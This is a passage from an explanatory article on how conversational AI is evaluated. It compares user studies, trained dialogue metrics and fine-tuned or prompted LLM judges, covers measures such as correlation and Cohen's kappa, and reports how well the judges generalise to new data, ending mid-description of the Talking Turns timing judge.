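# Evaluating conversational AI reproducibly: the limits of trained judges and user studies

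## How is conversational AI evaluated, and what are the two complaints?

Conversational AI is software that converses with people in writing or speech, such as chatbots, voice assistants and automated customer-service agents. Developers need to know whether a new version converses better than the old one, and researchers want to compare systems from different laboratories. They usually run a user study or use a judge model. In a user study, recruited people converse with the system, and researchers analyse the conversations or the ratings. A judge model is any model that scores or labels another system's conversations. Many judge models are trained on human conversations or ratings.

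Developers of newer benchmarks object to both human evaluations and trained judges. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) made both complaints in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, which introduced a test for full-duplex systems, spoken dialogue systems that listen and speak at the same time. They wrote that human evaluations are "expensive and difficult to reproduce" and that judges that work as classifiers "remain tied to specific training corpora". Their example of such a judge is Talking Turns, which was trained on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*).

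Lin and colleagues gave each complaint one sentence and no measurements, and they had a new benchmark to justify. But the complaints predate it. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) summarised the views of specialists who met in 2021. They said that human evaluation is expensive and inconsistent, and that automatic metrics generalise poorly and tend to do suspiciously well on the datasets their developers chose.

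### Why a conversation is hard to score

Almost any remark allows many good replies. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. In the recorded reply, the other person declines and asks to do something more active. A chatbot that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing has answered just as sensibly, yet the two replies share no words. What counts as a good reply also depends on the system's purpose. A restaurant booking system mainly has to get the facts right, as Mehri and colleagues point out, whereas a system for casual chat has to be engaging.

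A reply can also look fine on its own but fail in context. "What is your order number?" is a reasonable question unless the customer has already answered it. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, count this kind of re-asking, along with contradicting an earlier commitment, among the most damaging failures of the business agents they evaluate at Meta, and observe that neither is visible in any single turn. Evaluators therefore distinguish turn-level scoring, which rates each reply separately, from dialogue-level scoring, which rates the whole conversation. The repeated question could pass every time under turn-level scoring but would lower a dialogue-level score.

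A user's next words depend on what the system has just said. Luo and Gao note that if a tester tries out a new version of an agent by replaying a customer's recorded answers, an answer such as "yes" or "that one" stops making sense as soon as the new version asks a different question.

In speech, timing also matters. Speakers overlap in over 40% of conversational turns, according to earlier research that Lin and colleagues cite, and a full-duplex system has to decide from moment to moment whether to keep talking. It should continue if the listener says "uh-huh", which linguists call a backchannel (a short listener sound that does not claim the turn), but stop if the listener says "Wait, I meant Tuesday." A transcript with alternating turns loses most of this timing information.

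### How word overlap gave way to learned judges

Early automatic scoring accounted for almost none of these difficulties. Researchers borrowed measures from machine translation and summarisation that compare a system's reply with a reference reply from the original conversation. The best known, BLEU, calculates the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then combines the four shares in a geometric mean, with a penalty for short replies. Because a geometric mean multiplies its parts, a reply that has no four-word sequence in common with the reference scores zero unless the software adds a small constant.

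Liu and colleagues tested whether such scores track human opinion. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and gathered five candidate replies to each, including one written by a person and one drawn at random. Twenty-five volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the best measure was a version of BLEU that counts matching sequences of at most two words. It correlated with people's ratings at 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and no other measure exceeded 0.2. On the Ubuntu chats, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95.

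The test used only a hundred replies per collection, and a single reference reply is about the hardest condition for a word-overlap score. Still, the gap between 0.39 and 0.95 is too large to attribute to noise. Liu and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human ratings instead, but worried that learning to judge conversation might be no easier than learning to converse.

Others soon took up the suggestion. Mehri and colleagues list ADEM (2017), a neural network that directly predicts the quality of a reply, among the early attempts. We can call ADEM a trained metric, a small judge model that learns from dialogue data to score replies or whole conversations. A fine-tuned judge is a large language model trained further on examples of judgments. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given instructions in a prompt, with no further training for the job. ADEM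 agreed with people much better than word overlap did, according to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), but it needed a significant amount of human-annotated data, which is where the complaint about training corpora began.

### Who supplies the user's turns, and who scores

*How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (2021) sorts evaluation methods into automatic, human and simulator-based. These categories combine two choices that a researcher can make separately: where the user's side of the conversation comes from, and who or what scores the result.

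The cheapest source of user turns is a recording or a fixed script. Every system under test gets the same input, which makes comparison easy, but the user cannot react. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that scoring single replies to a human-written history misses how a system performs over a whole conversation, and that user messages written in advance lead to shallow, unnatural exchanges. A simulated user, a program (usually a language model) that plays the human side, can react, though perhaps not as a person would. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) uses one, an automated examiner that talks with the spoken system in real time. The remaining option is to have a person converse with the system.

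Rules can score a conversation wherever a program can check the outcome. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) describes how τ-bench, a test of agents that carry out tasks for a user, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. Judge models score what nobody can write a rule for. Human scores come either from participants, who rate the conversation they have just had, or from third-party annotators, who label a recording of a conversation they took no part in. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) describes third-party annotation as the more recent practice for task-oriented systems. By 2020, the two most common formats were a choice between two single replies and a rating of a whole conversation on a numbered scale, according to *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020).

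| User's turns | Rules | Judge model | Third-party annotators | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded or scripted | Seconds until the system stops talking (Lin and colleagues) | Category of the system's reaction to overlapping speech (Lin and colleagues) | Ratings of single replies from 1 to 5 (Liu and colleagues) | Not possible |
| Simulated user | Final state of the database (τ-bench) | Scores for turn-taking and instruction following (*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*) | Ratings of 120 sessions, to check the judge (*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*) | Not possible |
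| Person | Length of the conversation | Labels on live customer conversations (Luo and Gao) | Labels on recorded conversations | Satisfaction rating |

Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 appears twice in the top row because it combines two scorers. A program measures the timing, and a prompted judge, GPT-4o, reads a transcript and sorts the system's reaction into one of four categories. The benchmark therefore uses a judge even though it came with a complaint about judges. That complaint does not apply to GPT-4o in the same form, because GPT-4o was not trained on a particular dialogue corpus to do this scoring, but someone still has to check its labels against people's.

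Most language model benchmarks use questions with known answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of the score, 17% a judge model and 13% human ratings. Exact matching needs an answer key, which conversation rarely has, so dialogue researchers depend heavily on judge models and human raters.

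### How researchers compare a judge with people

Testing an evaluation method is called meta-evaluation, and it nearly always means comparing the method's output with human judgments. For scores on a scale, the usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. If people rate five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, Spearman is 1 because the order is identical. Pearson is 0.89 because the jump to 100 breaks the straight line. Adding 20 points to every one of the judge's scores would change neither correlation, so neither can show that a judge is consistently too generous.

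*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* reports Pearson correlations of 0.59 to 0.69 between its judge and human annotators, and concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for people. That conclusion seems generous, because the square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so even 0.69 leaves about half the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

Yes-or-no labels need different measures. Suppose a detector looks for interruptions in 200 stretches of conversation, 20 of which contain one. It flags 16 of the 20, so its recall, the share of real events it finds, is 80%. It also flags 9 of the other 180, a false positive rate of 5%. Despite these respectable rates, 9 of its 25 flags are wrong, and its flags imply an interruption rate of 12.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

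Most detectors produce a score and turn it into a yes or no at some threshold, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold finds more real events but also raises more false alarms. ROC-AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random real event scores higher than a random non-event, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two real interruptions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-interruptions score 0.6 and 0.1, the real interruption scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and ROC-AUC is 0.75. A good ROC-AUC does not show where to set the threshold, which may need to move when the conversations change.

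Annotators disagree with each other too, and the raw percentage on which they agree can overstate their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 90 of 100 replies "good" and agree on 84, chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. Three annotators in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) scored between 0.09 and 0.14 on chance-corrected agreement, largely because almost all their ratings were at the top of the scale. A low kappa can therefore mean that the annotators were careless or just that most of the material deserved the same rating, and the raw figures help to tell which.

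Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa also need careful interpretation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges on human comparisons of chatbot answers and equated 85% raw agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. But the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. With two equally common verdicts, correcting for chance alone would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.70.

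### Repeatable, reproducible, valid

Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, takes the definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when repeated under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, such as the team, instrument or place. Her example is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. In 2021 a staff member weighed it twice on pocket scales and got 87.47 and 87.37 grams, then twice on bench scales and got 88.1 both times. Each instrument gave similar readings when used again, but the two instruments differed by more than half a gram. The score of one text classifier also varied, from 0.680 to 0.726, when several teams reran it under conditions as close to the original as they could manage.

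Papers that use the same automated benchmark can also use different judges. *DiffuPlex* (2026), which presents a faster full-duplex model, reports results on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 using the official prompt but gpt-5.6-luna as the judge instead of GPT-4o. If a system scores differently there than in a paper that used GPT-4o, some of the difference may come from the judge.

Validity is whether a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. A word count is perfectly repeatable but a poor measure of helpfulness. Norman and colleagues give a starker example, a judge that always picks the first of two answers. It would return the same verdicts on every run, whatever the answers contained. Two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, yet Qwen 3 8B showed a milder form of this bias. When each pair was presented in both orders, it favoured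 one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same split between consistency and agreement with people when judges scored answers on a scale. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3% of answers the same score three times in a row, but its scores correlated with people's at 0.275. The nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so noise in their ratings does not explain the judge's low correlation with them. The study was small, with two modest judges and 300 answers from a very weak model, and none of the material was dialogue.

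A measure whose results don't repeat cannot show much validity. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), the correlation between a measure and whatever it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can reach a correlation of at most about 0.63. The same limit applies to noisy human ratings. Even a flawless judge model could reach only about 0.63 when checked against ratings with a reliability of 0.40. The difficulty of repeating human evaluations therefore limits what anyone can prove about the judge models meant to replace them.

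## How well do judges of written dialogue work outside their training data?

Developers usually test a new judge model on material similar to its training data. Later users apply it to different conversations, often from newer systems, and sometimes want a different kind of verdict. Researchers have tested how judges perform under these conditions. The tests on dialogue mostly concern trained metrics, which were common until about 2023. The tests of fine-tuned judges are larger and more recent, but they mostly use single answers to instructions, maths problems and exam questions rather than conversations.

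### How a trained metric is made

The most direct way to build a judge is to collect human ratings and fit a model that predicts them. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) built ADEM this way in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. They took about a thousand conversations from Twitter and obtained four replies to each: two from programs that pick an existing reply, one from a neural network that writes its own, and one from a person. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers trained ADEM on 2,872 of the 4,104 rated replies and used the rest for tuning and testing.

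ADEM converts three pieces of text into vectors, which are lists of numbers: the conversation so far (c), the reference reply from the original conversation (r) and the candidate reply (x). It then computes

score = (cᵀMx + rᵀNx − α) / β

The matrices M and N determine which features of the candidate count as a match with the conversation and with the reference. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared differences between scores and ratings, with a penalty on large values in the matrices. Lowe and colleagues had already used ordinary conversation to train the part of the network that produces the vectors, so they needed the costly ratings only for M and N.

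On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.44 (Pearson), while the best word-overlap measure reached 0.15. ADEM was trained to minimize squared error, which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so it learned to give scores near the average rating. For example, it gave 3.4 to a reply that a person had rated 5.

Lowe and colleagues also tested whether ADEM could score systems absent from its training data. For each of the four sources of replies, they retrained ADEM without that source and tested it on that source alone. The correlation averaged 0.13 across the four sources and was 0.03 for one of the retrieval programs. Some of this drop would probably occur anyway, because replies from a single source vary less in quality than replies from all four. Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM generalises to every source except that one, but this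 is a generous reading because the other three correlations are between 0.15 and 0.20. They left other kinds of conversation for future work. Two years later, *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that reversing the order of the words could distort ADEM's scores.

The other common method needs no ratings. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, trained a network to tell the reply that really followed a remark from a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the corpus. Suppose someone asks, "Where should we eat tonight?" The real reply might be "There's a good noodle place by the station," and the random one "My laptop won't start." The network scores both, and training minimises

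loss = max(0, Δ − s(real) + s(random))

where s is the score and Δ is the margin by which the real reply should win. With a margin of 0.5, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.3, and training pushes them further apart. If the random reply scores only 0.2, the real one already wins by more than the margin, the loss is zero, and nothing changes. Any large collection of conversations supplies such pairs for free. Tao and colleagues used about 1.4 million exchanges from the Chinese forum Douban.

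RUBER averages this score with a second one, which measures how similar the candidate is to the reference reply. Its combined scores correlated with the ratings of nine volunteers at 0.46 for a retrieval system and 0.45 for a system that generates its replies. The volunteers' average agreement with one another was 0.49 and 0.47, so RUBER seemed to judge replies about as well as another person.

Most later metrics used some version of this next-reply training, usually on top of BERT or another pretrained language model. A metric trained without human ratings is less tied to a particular dataset, because anyone can retrain it on new conversations without paying annotators. But it still learns what counts as a plausible reply from one corpus.

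### Trained metrics on unfamiliar conversations

By 2021, developers had built dozens of such metrics and tested them on different data. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on the same 10 datasets of rated conversations, using the released models where possible. The table gives turn-level Pearson correlations with human ratings for four of them. USR combines separate models of fluency, relevance and the use of supplied facts. GRADE models how the topic changes during the conversation. MAUDE, like RUBER, is trained to distinguish real replies from random ones.

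| Metric and its training data | Topical-Chat (introduced with USR) | PersonaChat (introduced with USR) | ConvAI2 (introduced with GRADE) | DailyDialog (introduced with GRADE) | Twitter (DSTC6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, trained on Topical-Chat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GRADE, trained on DailyDialog | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| MAUDE, trained on PersonaChat | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
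| ADEM, trained on Twitter | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

USR and GRADE each outperform the other on the two datasets that their own developers introduced. A low correlation on a new dataset could simply mean that the dataset is harder or its ratings are noisier, but a difference in difficulty would push both metrics in the same direction and could not produce this reversal. The pattern is even plainer for MAUDE, which was trained on PersonaChat. It reaches a correlation of 0.35 only on PersonaChat and ConvAI2, which derives from PersonaChat, and is no better than chance on Topical-Chat and DailyDialog.

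ADEM did best on Twitter, as expected, but scored only 0.15, about a third of what Lowe and colleagues had measured on their own Twitter data. METEOR, a word-overlap measure with no dialogue training, scored 0.31 on the same replies.

The source of the conversations is only part of the explanation. USR scored 0.06 on the DailyDialog replies that came with GRADE, but 0.58 on another set of replies to DailyDialog conversations. The second set mixed human replies with replies from a simple older network, which differ so much in quality that they are easy to tell apart. GRADE's replies came from stronger systems and are closer in quality. Yeh and colleagues saw the same contrast across many metrics. A metric can therefore stop working when the system under test improves, even if the conversations stay the same.

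Most metrics did worse at scoring whole conversations. Yeh and colleagues used two datasets with dialogue-level ratings, FED and DSTC9. The FED metric, introduced with the FED dataset, had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.22 on that dataset and 0.13 on DSTC9. DynaEval, which models how the turns of a conversation depend on each other, reached 0.50 on FED but only 0.09 on DSTC9. FlowScore rose from −0.07 on FED to 0.15 on DSTC9, where it was the highest of any metric. The DSTC9 ratings may therefore be too noisy for any metric to predict well, which would partly explain DynaEval's drop. USR and GRADE, built to score single replies, were close to zero on both datasets.

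Developers often care more about which system is better than about single conversations. To test how well metrics compare systems, Yeh and colleagues averaged each metric's scores for every system and correlated the averages with the systems' average human ratings. This system-level correlation can be high even when the scores of individual conversations are inaccurate, because averaging cancels out random errors. FlowScore's correlation was 0.15 for individual conversations but 0.91 across the 20 systems in DSTC9. A high correlation on one dataset may not carry over to another. GRADE reached 0.78 on the 11 systems of the Twitter dataset but −0.67 on the DSTC9 systems, where it tended to score the worse systems higher.

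Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics perform best on the data their developers first tested them on. They suggested that this may be because the metrics were trained on similar data, or because the developers designed them around quirks of that dataset or tuned their settings on it. A plain average of all the metrics was a fairly effective remedy. It reached 0.46 on Topical-Chat and 0.52 on PersonaChat, better than USR, which was first tested on those two datasets.

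The eleventh Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC11), part of a recurring research competition, then sought to encourage metrics that remain reliable when the language or wording changes. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge. The organisers supplied about 390,000 human conversations from 18 datasets for training. Much of the test material was new and consisted of rated conversations between people and chatbots, including ChatGPT and several Chinese systems. In one task, entrants had to build a single metric that works in English, Chinese and Spanish. In the other, they had to build one that still matches human ratings after a program has reworded the English conversations. The organisers' baseline combined two pretrained multilingual models.

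The judges' agreement with people varied widely by language. At turn level, the baseline's Spearman correlation with people was 0.29 in English and 0.08 in Chinese, and one team's entry fell from 0.37 in English to 0.07 in Chinese. The winning team reached 0.48 in English, 0.39 in Chinese and 0.59 in Spanish. At dialogue level, the winner's official average was 0.69, but that includes a Spanish result based on three conversations. The average for English and Chinese alone was 0.62, against 0.35 for the baseline.

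On the rewording task, three of the five teams beat the baseline at turn level, but none did at dialogue level. There the baseline scored 0.48, and the best team, which had won everything else, scored 0.30. The ranking is uncertain because the test had only 59 conversations, but it gives no sign that the entries had solved the problem.

The winning entry, the most robust in a 2023 contest for dialogue metrics, relied partly on a prompted judge. It was a weighted sum of scores from several trained models and from ChatGPT, which the team had prompted to rate each quality. The team learned the weights from part of the development data.

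*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) reports that 11 teams registered for the following edition but only three took part. Two entered the task on dialogue-level metrics, and the organisers' baseline beat both overall. In a second task, on detecting unsafe content, the teams did very well on a multilingual test. None beat the baseline on a test of cultural differences, even though its ROC-AUC was only 0.51, which is close to chance.

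### How a fine-tuned judge is made

A fine-tuned judge starts from a large language model already trained on a great deal of text, so one might hope that it would depend less on its examples than ADEM did. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Developers first collect instructions, answers from various models, and verdicts on those answers. They then fix a prompt template, which may ask for the better of two answers (pairwise) or a score for one answer (pointwise). Finally, they train the model to produce the recorded verdict, sometimes with an explanation, from the filled-in template.

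Huang and colleagues studied four judges made in this way, with 7 or 13 billion parameters each:

- PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5's choices between the answers of five models.
- JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers by 11 models, and gives each answer in a pair a score.
- Auto-J learned from human preferences, and can both compare two answers and score one.
- Prometheus scores single answers against a stated criterion. GPT-4 generated its instructions, answers and scores.

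Three of the four judges therefore learned to imitate another model's verdicts, which may not match those people would give. None of them specialises in dialogue.

### Four judges on one another's tests

Each judge's developers had built its test set in much the same way as its training data, and each judge had done about as well on its own test set as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Huang and colleagues ran every judge on every test set, changing the prompts as little as possible. They also tested the judges on MT-bench, which involves judging exchanges of more than one turn. All four judges had been trained only on single turns.

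| Judge | JudgeLM test, pairwise (accuracy) | PandaLM test, pairwise (accuracy) | Auto-J test, pairwise (agreement) | Prometheus test, pointwise (Pearson) | MT-bench, multi-turn (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
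| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Performance dropped most when judges had to give a different kind of verdict from the one they were trained to give. Prometheus, trained to score single answers, correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores on its own test, but it was right only 25% of the time when it had to choose between two answers on JudgeLM's test. The format explains part of that result. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus score the two answers separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54%, still far below JudgeLM's. JudgeLM and PandaLM, trained to compare answers, reached correlations of only about 0.4 when they had to score single answers. Auto-J, which was trained on both tasks, reached 0.61.

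The judges handled new data better when it came in a familiar form. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was almost as accurate as PandaLM, and Auto-J scored three points higher than PandaLM. Huang and colleagues write that all four judges perform best on their own training schemes. This is true of the form of the verdict, but their results don't show that each judge is the best on its own dataset.

The multi-turn column is the closest this study comes to judging conversations. GPT-4 led the four judges by 12 to 18 points there, but led the three pairwise judges by only 4 to 8 points on PandaLM's test. The longer exchanges therefore seem to have put the fine-tuned judges at a further disadvantage. However, MT-bench differs from the other tests in more than length, and nobody ran the same material in a single-turn version.

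Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned each language model into a "task-specific classifier", a program that sorts inputs into the categories of its training set and has lost its general abilities. To test this, they trained three kinds of new judge on each of the four training sets. The first wrote its verdict as text, like the original judges. The second used the same 7-billion-parameter model but had a simple output layer that only picks a category or a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that cannot hold a conversation.

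The three versions scored nearly the same, with 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. DeBERTa fell clearly behind only on Auto-J's test, perhaps because many of the texts there exceed its maximum length. The three new judges are quite different models, but they learned nearly the same function from the same labels. On Prometheus's test their scores correlated with each other at 0.95 or more, and with GPT-4's at about 0.63.

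Although the ability to write and reason added little on these tests, a capable model might match a small classifier on an easy test and still do more elsewhere. However, when Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, neither did so, and both kept to their usual output format. Telling Auto-J to look specifically for toxic language also made little difference: its accuracy was 87.4% with the special instruction and 87.7% with the original prompt.

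In a third prompt experiment, adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68% to 41%. This is weaker evidence against trained judges than it looks, because the examples also cut the accuracy of GPT-4, which had no special training as a judge, from 76% to 65%.

These comparisons use a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, now three years old. Developers can prompt much stronger models today and fine-tune judges from much better base models, so the table doesn't show how large the current gap is. GPT-4 also supplied the reference verdicts for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, so a high score on those tests means agreement with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues did no manual checking of their own.

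### How long a fine-tuned judge stays useful

A judge also becomes outdated, because the systems it scores keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this by collecting nine language models' answers to questions with known answers. The questions were olympiad-style maths problems and MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The models fell into two clear groups. On the maths problems, the weaker and mostly older models were right 17 to 26% of the time, and the stronger ones 42 to 50%.

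For each question, Singh and colleagues paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style. They trained judges on either the weak models' answers or the strong models' answers, using three base models and three training methods: imitating good judgments, learning from pairs of good and bad judgments (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and combining the two. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

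They then defined several differences in accuracy. The table gives their ranges in percentage points over all the base models and training methods.

| Measure | What it compares | Maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A judge trained on weak models' answers: its accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Refresh advantage | On strong answers: a judge trained on strong answers minus one trained on weak answers | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
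| Backward compatibility | On weak answers: a judge trained on strong answers minus one trained on weak answers | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Question generalisation | Accuracy on new questions minus accuracy on new answers to questions from training | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges are not future-proof. But their raw scores on the maths problems show that the three base models, before any judge training, also did worse on the stronger models' answers, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Stronger models' mistakes are apparently harder for any judge to spot, and that alone could account for nearly all the measured loss.

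The refresh advantage is better evidence that judges become outdated, because it is the difference between two judges' results on the same answers. Training on up-to-date answers helped in every case, by 4.1 points on average in maths. Newly trained judges lost little on old answers and sometimes did better, so a developer who retrains a judge can usually use it to compare new systems with old ones.

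New questions reduced the judges' accuracy at least as much as new answers did. On maths problems unseen in training, the judges were on average 4.9 points less accurate than on new answers to familiar problems. The base models showed almost no difference (0.3 points), so the loss here comes from the training. The largest losses, around 10 points, were in judges trained from the largest base model, which was also the most accurate overall. The new problems came from the same collection as the old ones, so accuracy would probably fall further on questions from another subject.

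To avoid retraining judges from scratch whenever new systems appear, Singh and colleagues tried continual training. They took the maths judges that had been trained on weak answers with DPO and trained them further on strong ones, for roughly a third as many steps as a full retraining. On strong answers, this added 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three base models. The continually trained judges' raw scores are still about 4 points below those of the retrained ones, although Singh and colleagues write that continual training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. On weak answers, one judge gained 0.7 points and the other two lost 1.1 and 1.7. A longer run might have helped more.

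### Why developers still use fine-tuned judges

Even with these losses, fine-tuning made Mistral-24B, the largest base model in the study by Singh and colleagues, better at judging strong maths answers. It judged 38% of them correctly before any training, 65% after the combined training on weak answers, and 71% after the same training on strong answers. The out-of-date judge was thus 6 points worse than the fresh one but 27 points better than the untrained model. However, a developer's real alternative is usually a larger prompted judge, not the same model without training.

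Fine-tuned judges perform well in-domain compared with larger prompted judges. In tests by Huang and colleagues, each of the four fine-tuned judges beat GPT-3.5 on its own test set. Prometheus also beat GPT-4, by 0.86 to 0.74. The reference scores came from an earlier version of GPT-4, so Prometheus matched that version's scoring more closely than a later GPT-4 did. This is an advantage for developers who want a low-cost copy of a fixed standard.

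A fine-tuned judge can give more repeatable results than a prompted commercial model, even where it agrees less well with people. Its weights stay the same as long as somebody keeps the file. Huang and colleagues note that the opacity of commercial models makes evaluations that rely on them hard to reproduce. A judge with 7 billion parameters also runs on a laboratory's own hardware, so the laboratory pays no fee for each verdict and sends no private conversations to another company.

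Huang and colleagues also combined a fine-tuned judge with GPT-4. The fine-tuned judge assesses each case first, and their method measures its certainty by how widely its probabilities spread over the possible next words. The method then subtracts the same figure for the base model, to isolate the confidence that came from the judge training, and sends the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. On four test sets this raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, while GPT-4 alone scored 78.9% at twice the fee. The method works because the fine-tuned judge tends to be less certain on material unlike its training data, so the same measure could warn developers when they are using a judge on such material.

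### How much of this applies to dialogue

Only two of the tests that Huang and colleagues ran involve conversation. One is MT-bench, and the other measures how well judges find made-up facts in dialogue replies. On the second, Auto-J was right 63% of the time and Prometheus 51%, compared with 72% for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4. The results of both tests fit the general pattern, but neither test measures whether a conversation as a whole went well. The study by Singh and colleagues contains no dialogue. The effects they measured should also appear in dialogue, since new chatbots correspond to their strong answers and new topics to their unseen questions, but there is no evidence that the sizes would be similar. The losses differed by a factor of two or more even between maths and general exam questions.

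*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of language models as judges of dialogue, covering 30 models on 12 datasets of rated conversations. None of the models had been trained specifically to judge dialogue. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.55 for single replies, averaged over five qualities, and at 0.64 for whole conversations. The trained metrics that Yeh and colleagues tested rarely did as well outside their training data, although the two studies' datasets only partly overlap.

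Results from the open models in the study suggest that the breadth of training matters more than whether a model was trained at all. Scores from LLaMA-7B, which was trained only to continue text, correlated with the ratings of single replies at 0.08. Alpaca-7B, the same model after training on a wide range of instructions, reached 0.33. Two larger models with a common base, Tulu-13B and Vicuna-13B, reached 0.44 and 0.30, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to Tulu's more varied instructions. General instruction training seems to have made these models better judges of dialogue, whereas the narrow training used by Huang and colleagues left their models unable to follow a changed instruction.

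Where Zhang and colleagues lacked human ratings, they used GPT-4's, including for every dialogue-level rating in five of the six datasets. Several of the open models, including Tulu, had been trained partly on GPT-4's output, so some of their agreement with the ratings may come from that training. On the data that people had rated, GPT-4 was the best judge on average, ahead of ChatGPT by 0.09 for single replies and 0.04 for whole conversations.

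## Can a judge trained on telephone calls assess other spoken conversations?

A spoken dialogue system can give a sensible answer at the wrong moment, and a judge that reads transcripts will usually miss the mistake. In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a judge model that assesses only timing. Lin and colleagues had this judge in mind when they objected to classifiers tied to their training corpora.

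Earlier automatic evaluations of timing counted events over a whole recording, such as overlaps per minute. These counts show whether a system talks over its user about as often as people talk over each other, but not whether a particular overlap was a well-placed "right" or a rude interruption. Arora and colleagues wanted to judge each event, but considered human judgments at that level of detail too expensive and slow. They trained a model on recorded conversations instead, because the speakers had already decided, moment by moment, when to talk and when to wait.

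### How the judge reaches a verdict

The recordings came from Switchboard, the collection of telephone conversations. Arora and colleagues used 2,000 conversations for training, 300 for choosing settings and 138 for testing. They cut the audio into chunks of 40 milliseconds, and a program gave each chunk one of five labels:

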